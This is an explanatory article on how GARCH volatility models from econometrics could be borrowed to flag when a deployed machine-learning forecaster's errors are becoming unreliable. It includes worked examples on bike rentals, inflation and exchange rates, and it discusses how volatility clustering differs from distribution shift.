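# GARCH volatility models as a precedent for flagging when a deployed AI system is unreliable

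## What is being borrowed from finance, and for what purpose

GARCH (generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity) models are statistical models that forecast the size of the next error or price change from the sizes of recent ones. Robert Engle published the first model of the family, ARCH, in 1982, and Tim Bollerslev generalised it in 1986. Financial firms use these models to estimate risk over the coming days. People who run machine-learning systems have a related problem, because they need to know when a system's errors are no longer as tolerable as they were in testing. GARCH is a candidate precedent because it needs only a record of past errors, not access to the inner workings of the system that produced them.

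### A forecaster that is right on average

A bike-hire company might use a learned model to forecast daily rentals, giving each forecast a range that should contain the true count 80% of the time. Over a year, the range contains the count on about 80% of days, as it should, but it misses far too often in summer, when demand peaks. This example is close to a real one. Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, found this pattern in three large pretrained forecasters, whose 80% ranges contained fewer than 60% of the outcomes in some runs of 100 forecasts.

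The range can miss at an acceptable rate over the year but too often in one season. As an invented example, suppose it misses on 73 days out of 365, exactly the permitted 20%, and that 39 of those misses fall in the 92 days of June, July and August. It then misses on 42% of summer days and about 12% of the others.

These ideas have standard names. The *error* on a given day is the true count minus the forecast. The *variance* of the errors is their average squared distance from their mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, gives a typical error size in bikes. The range is a *prediction interval*, and the share of outcomes it may miss is the *miss rate*, written α, here 20%. *Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals, and *local coverage* is coverage over a recent window, such as the last 100 forecasts. The company's coverage over the year is 80%, but its local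 coverage by the end of August is much lower.

Summer errors a little less than twice as large as those in other months can cause this. If the interval is always the forecast plus or minus 1,000 rentals, and the errors are normally distributed around zero, summer coverage of 58% implies a standard deviation of about 1,240 rentals, and coverage of 88% in the other months implies about 650. Intervals of plus or minus 1,590 in summer and 830 in the rest of the year would have covered 80% of outcomes in both periods.

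A fixed margin can at best suit the *unconditional variance*, the long-run average variance of the errors, which does not depend on recent history. In July the company needs the *conditional variance*, σ²_t, which is the variance of the next error given everything observed so far. A GARCH model forecasts this quantity.

### Why the order of the days matters

One popular way to set the margin, called split conformal prediction, is to take 99 errors from days not used to fit the model, drop their signs, sort them from smallest to largest, and use the 80th as the margin. If the next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in that ranking, it has an 80% chance of falling within the margin. The method doesn't assume that errors follow a normal distribution, or any other particular distribution. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz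 and colleagues, 2025) describes it.

The "equally likely" part depends on *exchangeability*, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) informally describes as a sequence being equally likely to appear in any order. Errors from a year of bike rentals are far from exchangeable because the large ones cluster in summer. If the company sets its margin from spring errors, the margin will be too narrow in July, however carefully the company sorts them.

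Stocker and colleagues give two everyday examples of how exchangeability can fail. In the first, a temperature forecaster gets its error margin from a long mild spell, and then a heat spike arrives. The weather still follows the same rules, but hot days tend to follow hot days, so the next error is likely to be large too. In the second, a viral video permanently triples a website's daily traffic, so a margin based on the months before the video is no longer valid. They prove that coverage suffers only mildly when a series keeps the same rules and its memory of the past fades fast enough. Their guarantees offer limited protection when the rules change, as they did for the website.

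### Distribution shift

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a deployed model receives and the data its developers built it on. X stands for the inputs (for the bike company, things like the date, the weather and recent rentals) and Y for the outcome. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of shift according to which part of the joint distribution P(X, Y) changes.

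- *Covariate shift*: P(X) changes while P(Y|X), the relation between input and outcome, stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. Faults can do it too, as when one software module reports Celsius and the rest of the system expects Fahrenheit.
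- *Label shift*: P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. During a flu outbreak a larger share of a clinic's patients have flu, but flu produces the same symptoms it always did. A diagnostic model that learned in a quiet year will underrate it.
- *Concept shift*: P(Y|X) changes. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, uses the names of soft drinks, which differ between regions of the United States. The drink is the same and the right word for it is different. Many authors call this concept drift.

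The bike company could easily encounter more than one of these shifts. A heatwave more extreme than any in the training data would be a covariate shift. Halving fares would cause a concept shift, because the same date and weather would now go with many more rentals. Concept shift is harder for a monitor to detect, because the model's predictions can go wrong while its inputs look exactly as they did before.

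Whether an ordinary summer counts as a distribution shift depends on the definition. Stocker and colleagues include seasonal patterns because the distribution in July differs from the one in January. That is consistent, but an operator who received a breakdown alert every summer would soon stop reading the alerts.

### Three meanings of "unreliable"

A *regime* is a stretch of time in which the process generating the errors follows the same rules. An operator who asks whether a system has entered an unreliable regime could be asking any of three questions, and a method that answers one may be no help with the others.

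In the plainest sense, a system is unreliable when its errors are larger than usual. The company sends vans to the wrong docks, and customers find no bikes. Someone can detect this by comparing recent errors with the historical record, without using the system's estimates of its own uncertainty.

Alternatively, errors may be larger than the system's stated uncertainty. This can be tested by dividing each error by the standard deviation the system stated for it, which gives a *standardised residual*. If the stated values are right, these residuals have a standard deviation of about 1. In the invented example, a margin of 1,000 rentals at 80% corresponds to a stated standard deviation of about 780. The residuals then have a standard deviation of about 1.6 in summer and 0.8 in the other months, so the stated uncertainty is too small in summer and too large in the rest of the year.

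The inputs may also be unlike those the developers used. Engineers of autonomous vehicles specify an "operational design domain", the conditions under which they are prepared to argue that the vehicle is safe. Hodge and colleagues point out that a Chinese traffic sign lies outside that domain for a car developed for Europe. An operator can notice such an input before anything goes wrong, and without ever learning the correct answer.

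Each of these conditions often occurs without the others. A weather service that widens its intervals before a storm may make larger errors than usual and still state its uncertainty correctly. A forecaster in a quiet month may make small errors but give intervals that are too narrow even for those errors. A camera system may still recognise pedestrians well in its first snowfall. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of academic and practitioner writing, describes the resulting trade-off: methods that track errors measure a loss of performance directly but need the true outcomes, while methods that track the data do not need outcomes but can detect harmless shifts.

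A GARCH model takes past errors as its input, so it can flag errors that are larger than usual. If its input is standardised residuals, it can also flag errors that are larger than the system's stated uncertainty. It gives no warning of unfamiliar inputs until they have produced errors.

### The argument from finance

AI practitioners may be overlooking useful monitoring methods that already exist in other fields. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and based on three workshops and 87 papers, raises this possibility. It also lists unsolved problems, including how to detect drift, how far performance may deviate before somebody should act, and what to do when true outcomes arrive late, cost too much or never come. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026)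 describes current practice as looking for drift in errors and inputs and sending alerts, which prompt an investigation, a repair to the data pipeline or a retraining of the model.

Econometricians faced a version of this problem decades ago. Their standard tool, least squares regression, assumes in its basic form that the errors have the same variance everywhere. *GARCH 101* (Engle, 2001) explains that when this assumption is false, the usual confidence intervals are too narrow and give "a false sense of precision". The older remedy treated the changing variance as a nuisance to correct for, whereas ARCH and GARCH models forecast it, producing a predicted variance for each error. This shift to forecasting the variance is the main thing borrowed from finance, arguably more than any particular equation.

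ARCH, the model that GARCH generalizes, began in macroeconomics. In his Nobel lecture, *Risk and Volatility*, Engle (2004) recalls devising it in 1979 to examine Milton Friedman's conjecture that unpredictable inflation causes recessions. The conjecture made sense only if uncertainty about inflation varied over time, and Engle needed a way to measure that. In British data the uncertainty did vary, but not in step with the business cycle. The models were then taken up mainly in finance, where the trade-off between risk and return is central and prices arrive daily or more often.

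GARCH forecasts how large the next error will be. A monitor must also decide when to raise an alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) treats that decision as a problem of detecting harmful shifts quickly while keeping the probability of a false alarm below a set limit.

The case for carrying GARCH over to deployed AI systems rests on four premises. The sections below test each of them.

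1. **The size of past errors predicts the size of the next.** Financial returns show *volatility clustering*: large changes tend to follow large ones and small changes small ones, whatever their sign. Engle adds that these spells end, so that a forecast should drift back towards the long-run average. A monitor that borrows the method assumes that a learned model's errors cluster in the same way, and that a bad week is a reason to expect a bad Monday.

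2. **Outcomes arrive soon enough to use.** A trader knows today's return when the market closes, and can use it in tomorrow's forecast. The bike company has its count by midnight. A lender that uses a model to predict whether customers will repay a five-year loan may wait years to find out.

3. **The fitted rule stays valid when conditions change.** A GARCH forecast moves every day, but the coefficients that determine how it moves are estimates from past data. In one of his examples Engle leaves them alone for more than a year and only feeds in the new returns. The borrowed argument needs the old coefficients to go on working in the very conditions that make an operator nervous.

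4. **Larger measured errors are the failure one wants to catch.** For an investor the measured quantity is money, and a large loss is itself the harm. Elsewhere someone has to choose what to measure, and the choice can be a poor one. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues report brought up the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are easy to get. A monitor built on GARCH assumes that the error it can measure is also the one that matters.

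## How GARCH models forecast the size of the next error

### The first uses were forecasts of inflation

In *Autoregressive Conditional Heteroscedasticity with Estimates of the Variance of United Kingdom Inflation*, Engle (1982) called the usual assumption of a constant error variance implausible. He cited McNees, who had found that economic forecasters' large errors tend to cluster together, as do their small ones.

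Economists could already let the variance depend on some outside variable, but then they had to know what was causing the uncertainty. Engle let it depend on the model's own recent errors instead. In the simplest version,

σ²_t = ω + a·e²_(t−1),

where e_(t−1) is the last error, and ω and a are coefficients that the economist estimates from data. A large error in either direction raises the forecast variance for the next period. The name ARCH describes this rule: "heteroskedasticity" means unequal variance, "conditional" means that the variance depends on what has already happened, and "autoregressive" means that it depends on the series' own past.

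Engle tried the method on British consumer prices from the second quarter of 1958 to the second quarter of 1977. He predicted each quarter's inflation from earlier inflation and real wages, and let the variance of the error depend on the last four squared errors, with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The forecast standard deviation averaged about 0.6% in the last four years of the 1960s and 1.5% from 1974 on.

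The timing of the misses is the most useful part of the result for monitoring a forecaster. If errors follow a normal distribution, about 3.5 of the 77 quarters should fall more than two standard deviations from the forecast. With a constant variance, Engle counted five, which is not alarming, but all five fell between early 1974 and mid-1976. With the ARCH variance, he counted three, and they were more spread out. The bike company's intervals had the same fault as the constant-variance model, because the number of misses was tolerable but they were clustered.

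The evidence is weak, though. Engle tested the model on the same 77 quarters he had used to fit it, and it only partly corrected the forecast intervals. In the 1970s, 12 errors were larger than one forecast standard deviation, compared with 13 under constant variance and an expected 9. Most of the improvement at that threshold was in the 1960s, when the constant-variance intervals had been too wide.

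Engle fixed the weights as a stopgap because he suspected that if he estimated four separate coefficients, some would violate the model's constraints, for instance by being negative. The same problem came up a few years later, when Tim Bollerslev was a doctoral student in San Diego and Engle's research assistant. Bollerslev (2022), in *The Story of GARCH*, recalls going over printouts with Engle when David Hendry, a visiting econometrician, asked whether a more general type of time-series model might suit the variance. Bollerslev programmed the first GARCH model the next day.

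Bollerslev added the previous period's variance to the ARCH equation. Bollerslev (1986), *Generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity*, applied the model to uncertainty about American inflation, using quarterly data from 1948 to 1983. The abstract of the working-paper version reports a better fit than ARCH and "a more plausible learning mechanism".

Bollerslev's first application, like Engle's, concerned how wrong a forecast of inflation was likely to be. *Modelling UK inflation uncertainty*, a Bank of England paper, explains that this differs from how much inflation moves, because inflation can vary a great deal without being uncertain if people can forecast it. Similarly, bike rentals may double every Saturday, but a model that has learned the weekly pattern can predict the increase. Because the original application concerned forecast error, it is closer to monitoring a learned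 model than the later financial applications are.

### GARCH(1,1), term by term

The version in widest use is GARCH(1,1), named for its one past squared error and one past variance:

σ²_t = ω + a·e²_(t−1) + b·σ²_(t−1).

The constant ω has to be positive. It keeps the forecast variance from sinking to zero after a run of accurate forecasts.

The coefficient a sets how strongly the forecast reacts to the latest error. It cannot be negative, because a large error would then lower the variance and could push it below zero. The model squares the error, so an overestimate of 500 rentals has the same effect as an underestimate of 500, and an error of 1,000 adds four times as much to the next variance as an error of 500.

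The coefficient b, which also cannot be negative, sets how much of the previous variance carries over. If we replace σ²_(t−1) with its own formula, then do the same for σ²_(t−2) and each earlier variance, yesterday's squared error has weight a, the one before it a·b, the one before that a·b², and so on back to the start of the record. With a = 0.10 and b = 0.85, the weights are 0.10, 0.085 and 0.072, falling to about 0.012 after two weeks. GARCH(1,1) is therefore an ARCH model with an unlimited number of past errors, whose weights decline by a fixed proportion at each step. It needs only three coefficients, which avoids Engle's problem with separate weights.

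The unconditional variance follows from taking averages. On average, the squared error equals the variance, so if the long-run average variance is V, then V = ω + a·V + b·V, and

V = ω/(1 − a − b).

This makes sense only if a + b is less than 1. The sum is the model's *persistence*, and it determines how slowly a burst of large errors fades. Substituting V for ω gives a form that many people find easier to remember:

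σ²_t = (1 − a − b)·V + a·e²_(t−1) + b·σ²_(t−1).

The new variance is a weighted average of the long-run level, the latest squared error and the previous variance.

### A worked example

Take ω = 0.05, a = 0.10 and b = 0.85. The long-run variance is 0.05/(1 − 0.95) = 1, so one unit is the forecaster's long-run standard deviation. Suppose that today's variance is also 1 and the forecaster makes an error of 4. Tomorrow's variance is

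0.05 + 0.10 × 16 + 0.85 × 1 = 2.5.

The standard deviation rises from 1 to about 1.58. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, an 80% interval has to widen from ±1.28 to ±2.03.

To forecast the variance for the day after tomorrow, one needs tomorrow's squared error, which nobody has seen yet. Its expected value is tomorrow's variance, 2.5, so the formula gives 0.05 + (0.10 + 0.85) × 2.5 = 2.425. Repeating the step gives the forecast variance k days ahead:

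V + (a + b)^(k−1) × (σ²_(t+1) − V),

where σ²_(t+1) is tomorrow's variance. The distance from the long-run level shrinks by the factor a + b each day. It halves in ln 0.5/ln(a + b) days, which is the *half-life* of the burst. Here that is about 13.5 days.

| Days ahead | Forecast variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 2.43 | 1.56 |
| 7 | 2.10 | 1.45 |
| 14 | 1.77 | 1.33 |
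| 28 | 1.38 | 1.17 |
| 56 | 1.09 | 1.04 |

These forecasts are made on the evening of the large error, and the operator should replace them as new errors arrive. If the system's next five forecasts were exactly right, the variance would fall to about 1.29, instead of the 2.16 predicted for that day. If another error of 4 arrived the next day, the variance would jump to 3.78. The half-life describes the average path, and in any particular case the variance can decay much faster or more slowly.

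The half-life is very sensitive to a + b when the sum is close to 1, as it usually is in financial data. A sum of 0.95 gives a half-life of 13.5 days, while 0.98 gives 34. *Answering the Skeptics* (Andersen and Bollerslev, 1998) reports estimates of a = 0.068 and b = 0.898 for the dollar's exchange rate against the German mark, based on five years of daily returns. These imply a half-life of 20 days. The paper's yen estimates, 0.104 and 0.844, imply 13. Even with five years of data, the standard error of a for the mark was about a quarter of the estimate. Few newly deployed AI systems have an error record that long, so the fitted half-life is likely to be rough. A sum very near 1 can also result from a structural break in the data rather than slow decay.

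### Fitting the coefficients

The usual method is maximum likelihood. For any trial values of ω, a and b, and some starting variance, the recursion assigns a variance to every error in the record. One then searches for the coefficients that make the observed errors most probable. With normal errors, that is the same as minimising the sum, over all days, of

½ × (ln σ²_t + e²_t/σ²_t).

The logarithm penalises variances that are too large, and the ratio penalises variances that are too small. In the worked example, an error of 4 gives a loss of 8 if the forecast variance was 1, but only about 3.7 if it was 2.5. An error of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.13 with a variance of 1 and 0.51 with a variance of 2.5. A model that always forecasts a high variance therefore has a slightly higher loss on every quiet day, so the best coefficients raise the variance only when large errors are likely.

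Economists usually need coefficients for both the forecast and its variance. Engle proved that in a regression whose variance rule treats positive and negative errors alike, one can estimate the two sets separately without losing precision in large samples. He recommended running an ordinary regression first, then fitting the variance to its residuals (the remaining errors). Someone monitoring a black-box forecaster has to work in this order anyway, because they cannot access the forecaster's coefficients. The proof covers regressions, not neural networks, but the recursion does not depend on how the forecaster produced its errors.

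### Testing whether there is anything to model

Fitting a GARCH model is a waste of effort if the errors don't cluster, and Engle's paper includes a simple test for clustering.

1. Take the forecaster's errors and square them.
2. Regress each squared error on a constant and the p squared errors before it.
3. Multiply the regression's R², the share of variation it explains, by the number of observations.
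4. Compare the result with a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom. A large value means that past error sizes help to predict the next one.

Checking whether the errors themselves are correlated is no substitute for testing their squares. In the British data, Engle found no significant correlation among the errors over six quarters, so one quarter's error did not help predict whether the next forecast would be too high or too low. But when he tested the squared errors over the previous four quarters (p = 4), the statistic was 15.2, well above the 9.5 needed for significance at the 5% level. With p = 1 it was not significant, so he would have missed the clustering had he looked back only one quarter. The bike company would also do well to look back further than one period, to at least a week.

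A positive result doesn't prove that the errors follow an ARCH process. Engle pointed out that the effect may come from a variable missing from the forecasting model, or from a change in the structure of the economy. ARCH might still be better than assuming constant variance, but finding the missing variable would be better than either. The bike company's errors would probably test positive every year because of the summer. The company could use a GARCH model, or it could let the margin depend on the month, which would widen the intervals on 1 June without waiting for the first large miss.

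One can also test for clustering after fitting the model, using the standardised residuals instead of the errors. If the model has captured the clustering, their squares should no longer be correlated. Andersen and Bollerslev ran this kind of check on their two exchange rates, looking back 30 days, and found no significant correlation. This is probably the most useful diagnostic for a deployed system, because one can run it without knowing the true variance.

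### Variants, and the defects they repair

Econometricians have proposed dozens of relatives of GARCH(1,1), many with acronyms of their own. A few differences matter for monitoring.

**No long-run level.** The exponentially weighted moving average is simpler than GARCH:

σ²_t = (1 − λ)·e²_(t−1) + λ·σ²_(t−1).

The exponentially weighted moving average is the GARCH(1,1) formula with ω = 0 and a + b = 1. The user picks λ, the weight on the previous variance, which is often 0.94 for daily financial data, and estimates nothing else. However, the variance has no long-run level to return to. With λ = 0.94, an error of 4 raises a variance of 1 to 1.9, and the forecast is then 1.9 for tomorrow, next week and next year. The constant term in GARCH provides a level to return to. Over a day or two the difference is small, so a team with only a few months of errors could reasonably begin with the moving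 average.

Share prices tend to become more volatile after a fall than after a rise of the same size. Finance researchers call this the *leverage effect*, because one proposed explanation is that a fall in a company's share price raises its debt relative to its equity. Ordinary GARCH cannot reproduce this effect because it squares each error, which discards the sign. The GJR model, named after Glosten, Jagannathan and Runkle, adds a coefficient g that applies only after negative errors, so their weight is a + g instead of a. If a = 0.05 and g = 0.10, an error of −4 adds 2.4 to the next variance and an error of +4 adds 0.8.

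Exponential GARCH (EGARCH) gets a similar result by modelling the logarithm of the variance. The logarithm can be negative while the variance stays positive, so the coefficients need no sign restrictions. For a learned forecaster, someone has to find out whether errors in one direction are worse, and if so, which direction. Bike rentals far below the forecast might be caused by a storm that will last for days, while rentals far above it might come from a single concert.

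Changing variance alone makes extreme errors more common than they would be under a normal distribution with constant variance, a pattern called heavy tails. Engle showed this for ARCH, and noted that methods designed to withstand outliers had ignored that outliers cluster and are therefore partly predictable. Financial errors often remain too extreme for a normal distribution even after each is divided by its forecast standard deviation. Under a normal distribution, an error of four standard deviations, like the one in the worked example, should occur about once in 43 years of daily forecasts.

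The usual fix keeps the recursion but replaces the normal distribution with Student's t, which has heavier tails. With five degrees of freedom and the same variance, Student's t produces an error of that size about once in 280 days. The change widens a 99% interval from 2.58 to 3.12 standard deviations either side of the forecast, but narrows an 80% interval from 1.28 to 1.14. An operator who cares about rare disasters therefore has more reason to use this variant than one who monitors 80% coverage.

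**Variance with its own shocks.** In a GARCH model, the past errors and the coefficients determine the next variance exactly. Nothing else can move it, so the variance cannot rise until a large error has occurred. *Stochastic volatility* models drop this restriction by giving the variance random shocks of its own. A typical version is

ln σ²_t = c + φ·ln σ²_(t−1) + η_t,

where η_t is a shock that nobody observes, φ plays a role like that of persistence, and c helps set the long-run level. This is often more realistic. Conditions can deteriorate on a day when the forecaster happens to be right. But even someone with the full record of errors can only estimate the current variance, and fitting the model takes more computation.

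Andersen and Bollerslev simulated a million days of returns from a stochastic volatility model, in which the variance has its own shocks, unlike in GARCH. The model's settings matched their exchange-rate estimates. One-day-ahead GARCH(1,1) forecasts explained about half of the variation in the true variance. That is good for so simple a rule, but a monitor built this way would still be wrong about current conditions fairly often.

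### Squared errors are a noisy yardstick

The researchers in that simulation knew the true variance, but an operator sees only errors. The obvious way to grade a variance forecast is to compare it with the squared error that followed, and for years GARCH models appeared to forecast very poorly by this measure. For the 260 weekdays from October 1992, Andersen and Bollerslev's forecasts explained 4.7% of the variation in squared daily returns for the mark and under 3% for the yen. Many earlier studies had similar results, and some researchers concluded that the models were of little practical use.

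Andersen and Bollerslev showed that the problem lay in judging the forecasts against the squared error. The squared error equals the variance multiplied by the square of a random draw with mean zero and variance 1. The squared draw averages 1, so the squared error equals the variance on average, but it can be far from it on any one day. If the draws are normal, the squared error is less than 46% of the true variance on half of all days, and more than 2.7 times the true variance on one day in ten.

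Even perfect forecasts would score badly against such a measure. If GARCH(1,1) is exactly true, the R² from comparing its forecasts with squared errors is

a²/(1 − b² − 2ab).

With the coefficients from the worked example, the formula gives an R² of 0.093, so a model with no faults would appear to explain 9% of what it was meant to predict. For the mark and the yen, the formula gives 6.4% and 9.6%. With normal errors, the R² cannot exceed one third if the squared errors have a finite variance, and heavy tails lower that limit.

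To measure each day's volatility more accurately, Andersen and Bollerslev divided the day into 288 five-minute intervals, squared the return in each and added up the squares. The result, now called *realised variance*, is far less noisy than a single squared daily return. When they compared the same GARCH forecasts with this measure, the R² rose from 4.7% to 47.9% for the mark and from about 2.5% to 39.2% for the yen.

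AI operators can seldom use this method. It works because returns in successive five-minute intervals are nearly uncorrelated and add up to the daily return. The bike company could compare hourly forecasts with hourly counts, but a wet afternoon would push several hourly errors in the same direction, and the sum of their squares would understate the uncertainty of the daily total. A system that makes one prediction per patient or per loan has no finer intervals to use. Bollerslev makes the same point about uses outside finance.

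The alternative is to average over many outcomes. If the variance forecasts are right, the squared standardised residuals should average about 1. With independent normal draws, the average of 100 of them has a standard deviation of about 0.14. An average of 1.25 would mean that the forecast variances were 20% too small, but it is less than two standard deviations from the expected value of 1. A hundred outcomes can therefore detect a large error in the variance forecasts but not a moderate one, and heavy tails make detection harder.

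### Does anything beat GARCH(1,1)?

Hansen and Lunde (2005), in *A forecast comparison of volatility models*, tested whether the extra complexity of the many GARCH variants produced better forecasts. They compared 330 ARCH-type models on data they had not used for fitting, drawn from the exchange rate between the German mark and the dollar and from returns on IBM shares. For the IBM data, they judged the forecasts against realised variance.

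The best of hundreds of rival models will probably beat the benchmark by luck alone. Hansen and Lunde therefore used a test for "superior predictive ability", which compares the best rival's advantage with what chance would produce among that many models. On the exchange rate, they found no evidence that any more sophisticated model outperformed GARCH(1,1). On IBM shares, GARCH(1,1) was clearly inferior to models that allow for a leverage effect.

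The split result is plausible because a fall in a share price is clearly bad news, whereas a fall in the mark is also a rise in the dollar. ARCH(1) lost clearly when it served as the benchmark, which suggests that the exchange-rate result was not just due to a weak test. Adding the past variance was therefore an improvement, but most later additions were harder to justify. Still, the study covered only two assets, and finding no evidence of a better model does not show that none exists.

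More recent comparisons mostly agree. *Long-memory GARCH via a two-dimensional Markov chain* (2026) introduces a model in which the influence of past errors fades more slowly than in GARCH, where it shrinks by a fixed proportion each step. On the last 30% of the data from six markets, the new model's average losses were similar to those of GARCH(1,1), and it was significantly better only on the KOSPI, a South Korean share index. An older long-memory model, FIGARCH, had a lower average loss than the new one in all six markets. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) describes volatility forecasting as a task with so little signal that simple and complex models often tie. Some of those ties must be due to noisy measures of actual volatility, which make real differences in skill hard to detect.

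*Generalized Autoregressive Score Trees and Forests* (2023) uses decision trees to let a GARCH model's coefficients differ between market conditions, and the resulting models forecast stock volatility significantly better than plain GARCH. Like Hansen and Lunde's IBM result, this suggests that the way to beat GARCH(1,1) is to add information that past squared errors leave out, such as the direction of the last error or the state of the market. A company that knows a heatwave is coming has this kind of information.

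Researchers who have intraday prices now often forecast realised variance directly instead of using GARCH, and Bollerslev himself writes that research on GARCH has passed the point of diminishing returns. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested several large pretrained forecasters without training them on the series they were forecasting. One of them, Sundial, was about as accurate at the daily horizon as the logarithmic version of HAR, a standard regression on realised volatility over the past day, week and month.

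GARCH nevertheless remains a standard baseline. *Calibration-Induced Degeneracy in LLM Financial Forecasting* (2026), for example, uses it as a baseline for language models that forecast next-day market risk. Bollerslev expects GARCH to stay in use wherever data are recorded too infrequently to calculate realised variance. He also lists applications outside economics, including rainfall, earthquakes, network capacity and machine failures.

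## How volatility clustering differs from distribution shift

Engle defined ARCH processes as having "nonconstant variances conditional on the past, but constant unconditional variances". GARCH processes have both properties if a + b is below 1. In the worked example, with ω = 0.05, a = 0.10 and b = 0.85, the conditional variance changes every day while the long-run variance stays at 1. If the errors are normal, the conditional variance has a standard deviation of about 0.5 around that level. A day with a variance of 2.5 is therefore unusual, but it comes from the same process as the low-variance days.

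A process is *stationary* if its probabilities are the same over any stretch of time. Errors in June then have the same overall distribution as errors in December, even though seeing Tuesday's error helps predict the size of Wednesday's. High volatility in a stationary GARCH process tends to pass because the forecast variance drifts back to a fixed long-run level. A distribution shift changes the process itself, so the variance may never return to its old level.

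The condition a + b < 1 guarantees a finite long-run variance, but it is stricter than stationarity requires. Apart from the constant ω, each day multiplies the variance by a·z² + b, where z is that day's standardised residual. Horváth, Trapani and Wang (2025) explain in *Sequential Monitoring for Changes in GARCH(1,1) Models Without Assuming Stationarity* that the process is stationary if the average logarithm of this factor is negative, which can happen even when a + b is 1 or slightly more. In that case, the process keeps the same rules but has no finite long-run variance. With a = 0.30 and b = 0.80, the average is positive and the volatility grows without limit.

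Operators need to distinguish the two conditions because they call for different responses. An operator can widen the intervals and wait out a burst of volatility, but waiting doesn't help after a distribution shift, and someone has to retrain or repair the system.

Volatility clustering and distribution shift look much the same at first. Suppose the forecaster makes an error of 4, which raises the forecast variance to 2.5. If this is a burst, squared errors over the next ten days should average about 2.2. If the noise variance has risen permanently to 4, they should average 4, but that ten-day average has a standard deviation of about 1.8. Over 50 days the expected averages are 1.6 and 4, and the standard deviation falls to 0.8, so the two are easier to tell apart, but most operators would want to act sooner.

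### Five cases

Each case below starts with a forecaster whose errors average zero and have a long-run variance of 1. The operator fitted the GARCH model before the events in each case and keeps its coefficients fixed.

| What happens | Mean squared error afterwards | Average forecast variance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary burst of noise | 2.5 the next day, fading towards 1 | The same |
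| Noise variance rises for good from 1 to 4 | 4 | 3 |
| A constant bias of 2 appears | 5 | 3.67 |
| Inputs change but accuracy does not | 1 | 1 |
| Inputs move to where the model is confidently wrong, and no outcomes have arrived | Large, but unobserved | Drifts back to 1 |

During an ordinary burst of volatility, such as a week of storms, bike rentals are hard to predict. The GARCH model widens the prediction intervals and then narrows them again, which is what the company wants. Retraining the forecaster on the storm week would probably make it worse.

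A new concert arena opens and makes daily rentals permanently harder to predict, raising the variance of the forecast errors from 1 to 4. Averaging both sides of the GARCH equation gives m = 0.05 + 0.10 × 4 + 0.85 × m, where m is the new average forecast variance, so m = 3. The forecast variance rises by only two-thirds as much as the actual variance because ω is still set for the old level. In general, this fraction is a/(1 − b).

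The forecast variance closes 15% of its remaining distance to 3 each day, so it gets halfway there in four or five days, but it stays too low indefinitely. Intervals meant to cover 80% of outcomes cover a little over 70%, which is still much better than the 48% they would cover if the company had kept its original margin. The squares of the standardised residuals average at least 4/3 instead of 1, and about a hundred outcomes would usually be enough to raise suspicion. Refitting the model to the new errors fixes this, for instance by raising ω to 0.20.

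After the company cuts its fares, the forecast has a constant bias. Rentals exceed it by 2 units on average, with the same noise as before. The mean squared error is 2² + 1 = 5, and the forecast variance averages (0.05 + 0.10 × 5)/0.15 = 3.67. The operator gets a misleading warning, because the GARCH model treats a predictable error as unpredictable noise. The 80% intervals become almost twice as wide as they need to be, yet they cover only about two-thirds of outcomes, with nearly all the misses on one side.

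Adding 2 to every forecast would restore the coverage at the original width. GARCH cannot identify this correction because it squares the errors, which discards their signs. The average of the unsquared errors would reveal the problem quickly. Over ten days, it would be about 2, with a standard error of 0.32. A GARCH-based monitor should therefore track this average too.

Inputs can change without making a system less reliable. Suppose an autumn is wetter than any in a weather forecaster's training data, but the forecaster predicts it as accurately as it predicted drier ones. Its errors are the same size as before, so the GARCH model's variance forecast doesn't change. A monitor that compared the new weather data with the old would raise an alarm that someone would have to investigate. In this case, it is an advantage that the GARCH model uses only the forecaster's errors.

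Suppose a lender starts offering loans to self-employed people, and its model wrongly gives them a low risk of default. The GARCH recursion needs a squared error at every step, but the first defaults are months away. Until then, it can only forecast many steps ahead, and that forecast returns to the long-run level, as in the worked example. If the last errors to arrive were large, the predicted error therefore falls the longer the lender goes without evidence, making the model look more reliable. Only a test on the inputs could give a warning before the defaults arrive.

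### How a break can pass for persistence

In those cases the operator had fitted the coefficients before the change. If the data used for fitting already contain a structural break, the estimates themselves are wrong. *Persistence in Variance, Structural Change, and the GARCH Model* (Lamoureux and Lastrapes, 1990) uses daily stock returns and a simulation to show that a GARCH model can overstate persistence when it omits shifts in the variance.

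A GARCH model has only one long-run variance level. If the noise variance in a record is 1 in the first half and 4 in the second, the model fits both halves well only if its forecast can settle near the current variance. That requires the share a/(1 − b) to be close to 1, which is the same as a + b being close to 1. Maximum likelihood therefore favours a high persistence, even if the errors within each half don't cluster at all.

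Mikosch and Stărică, in *Is it really long memory we see in financial returns?*, give a formula for this effect. If a record joins pieces from two GARCH processes, the estimated persistence is roughly

1 − c₁/(c₂ + (V₁ − V₂)²),

where V₁ and V₂ are the two long-run variances and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend on the coefficients. The larger the difference between the variances, the closer the estimate is to 1. The formula applies to the Whittle estimator, an alternative to maximum likelihood that works with the frequencies in a series. In a simulation, they found that a version of maximum likelihood behaved in the same way. The true sum a + b was 0.85 for the first 1,000 observations, and the estimates varied between 0.75 and 0.90. After a switch to a process with a different variance, the estimate climbed to 1.

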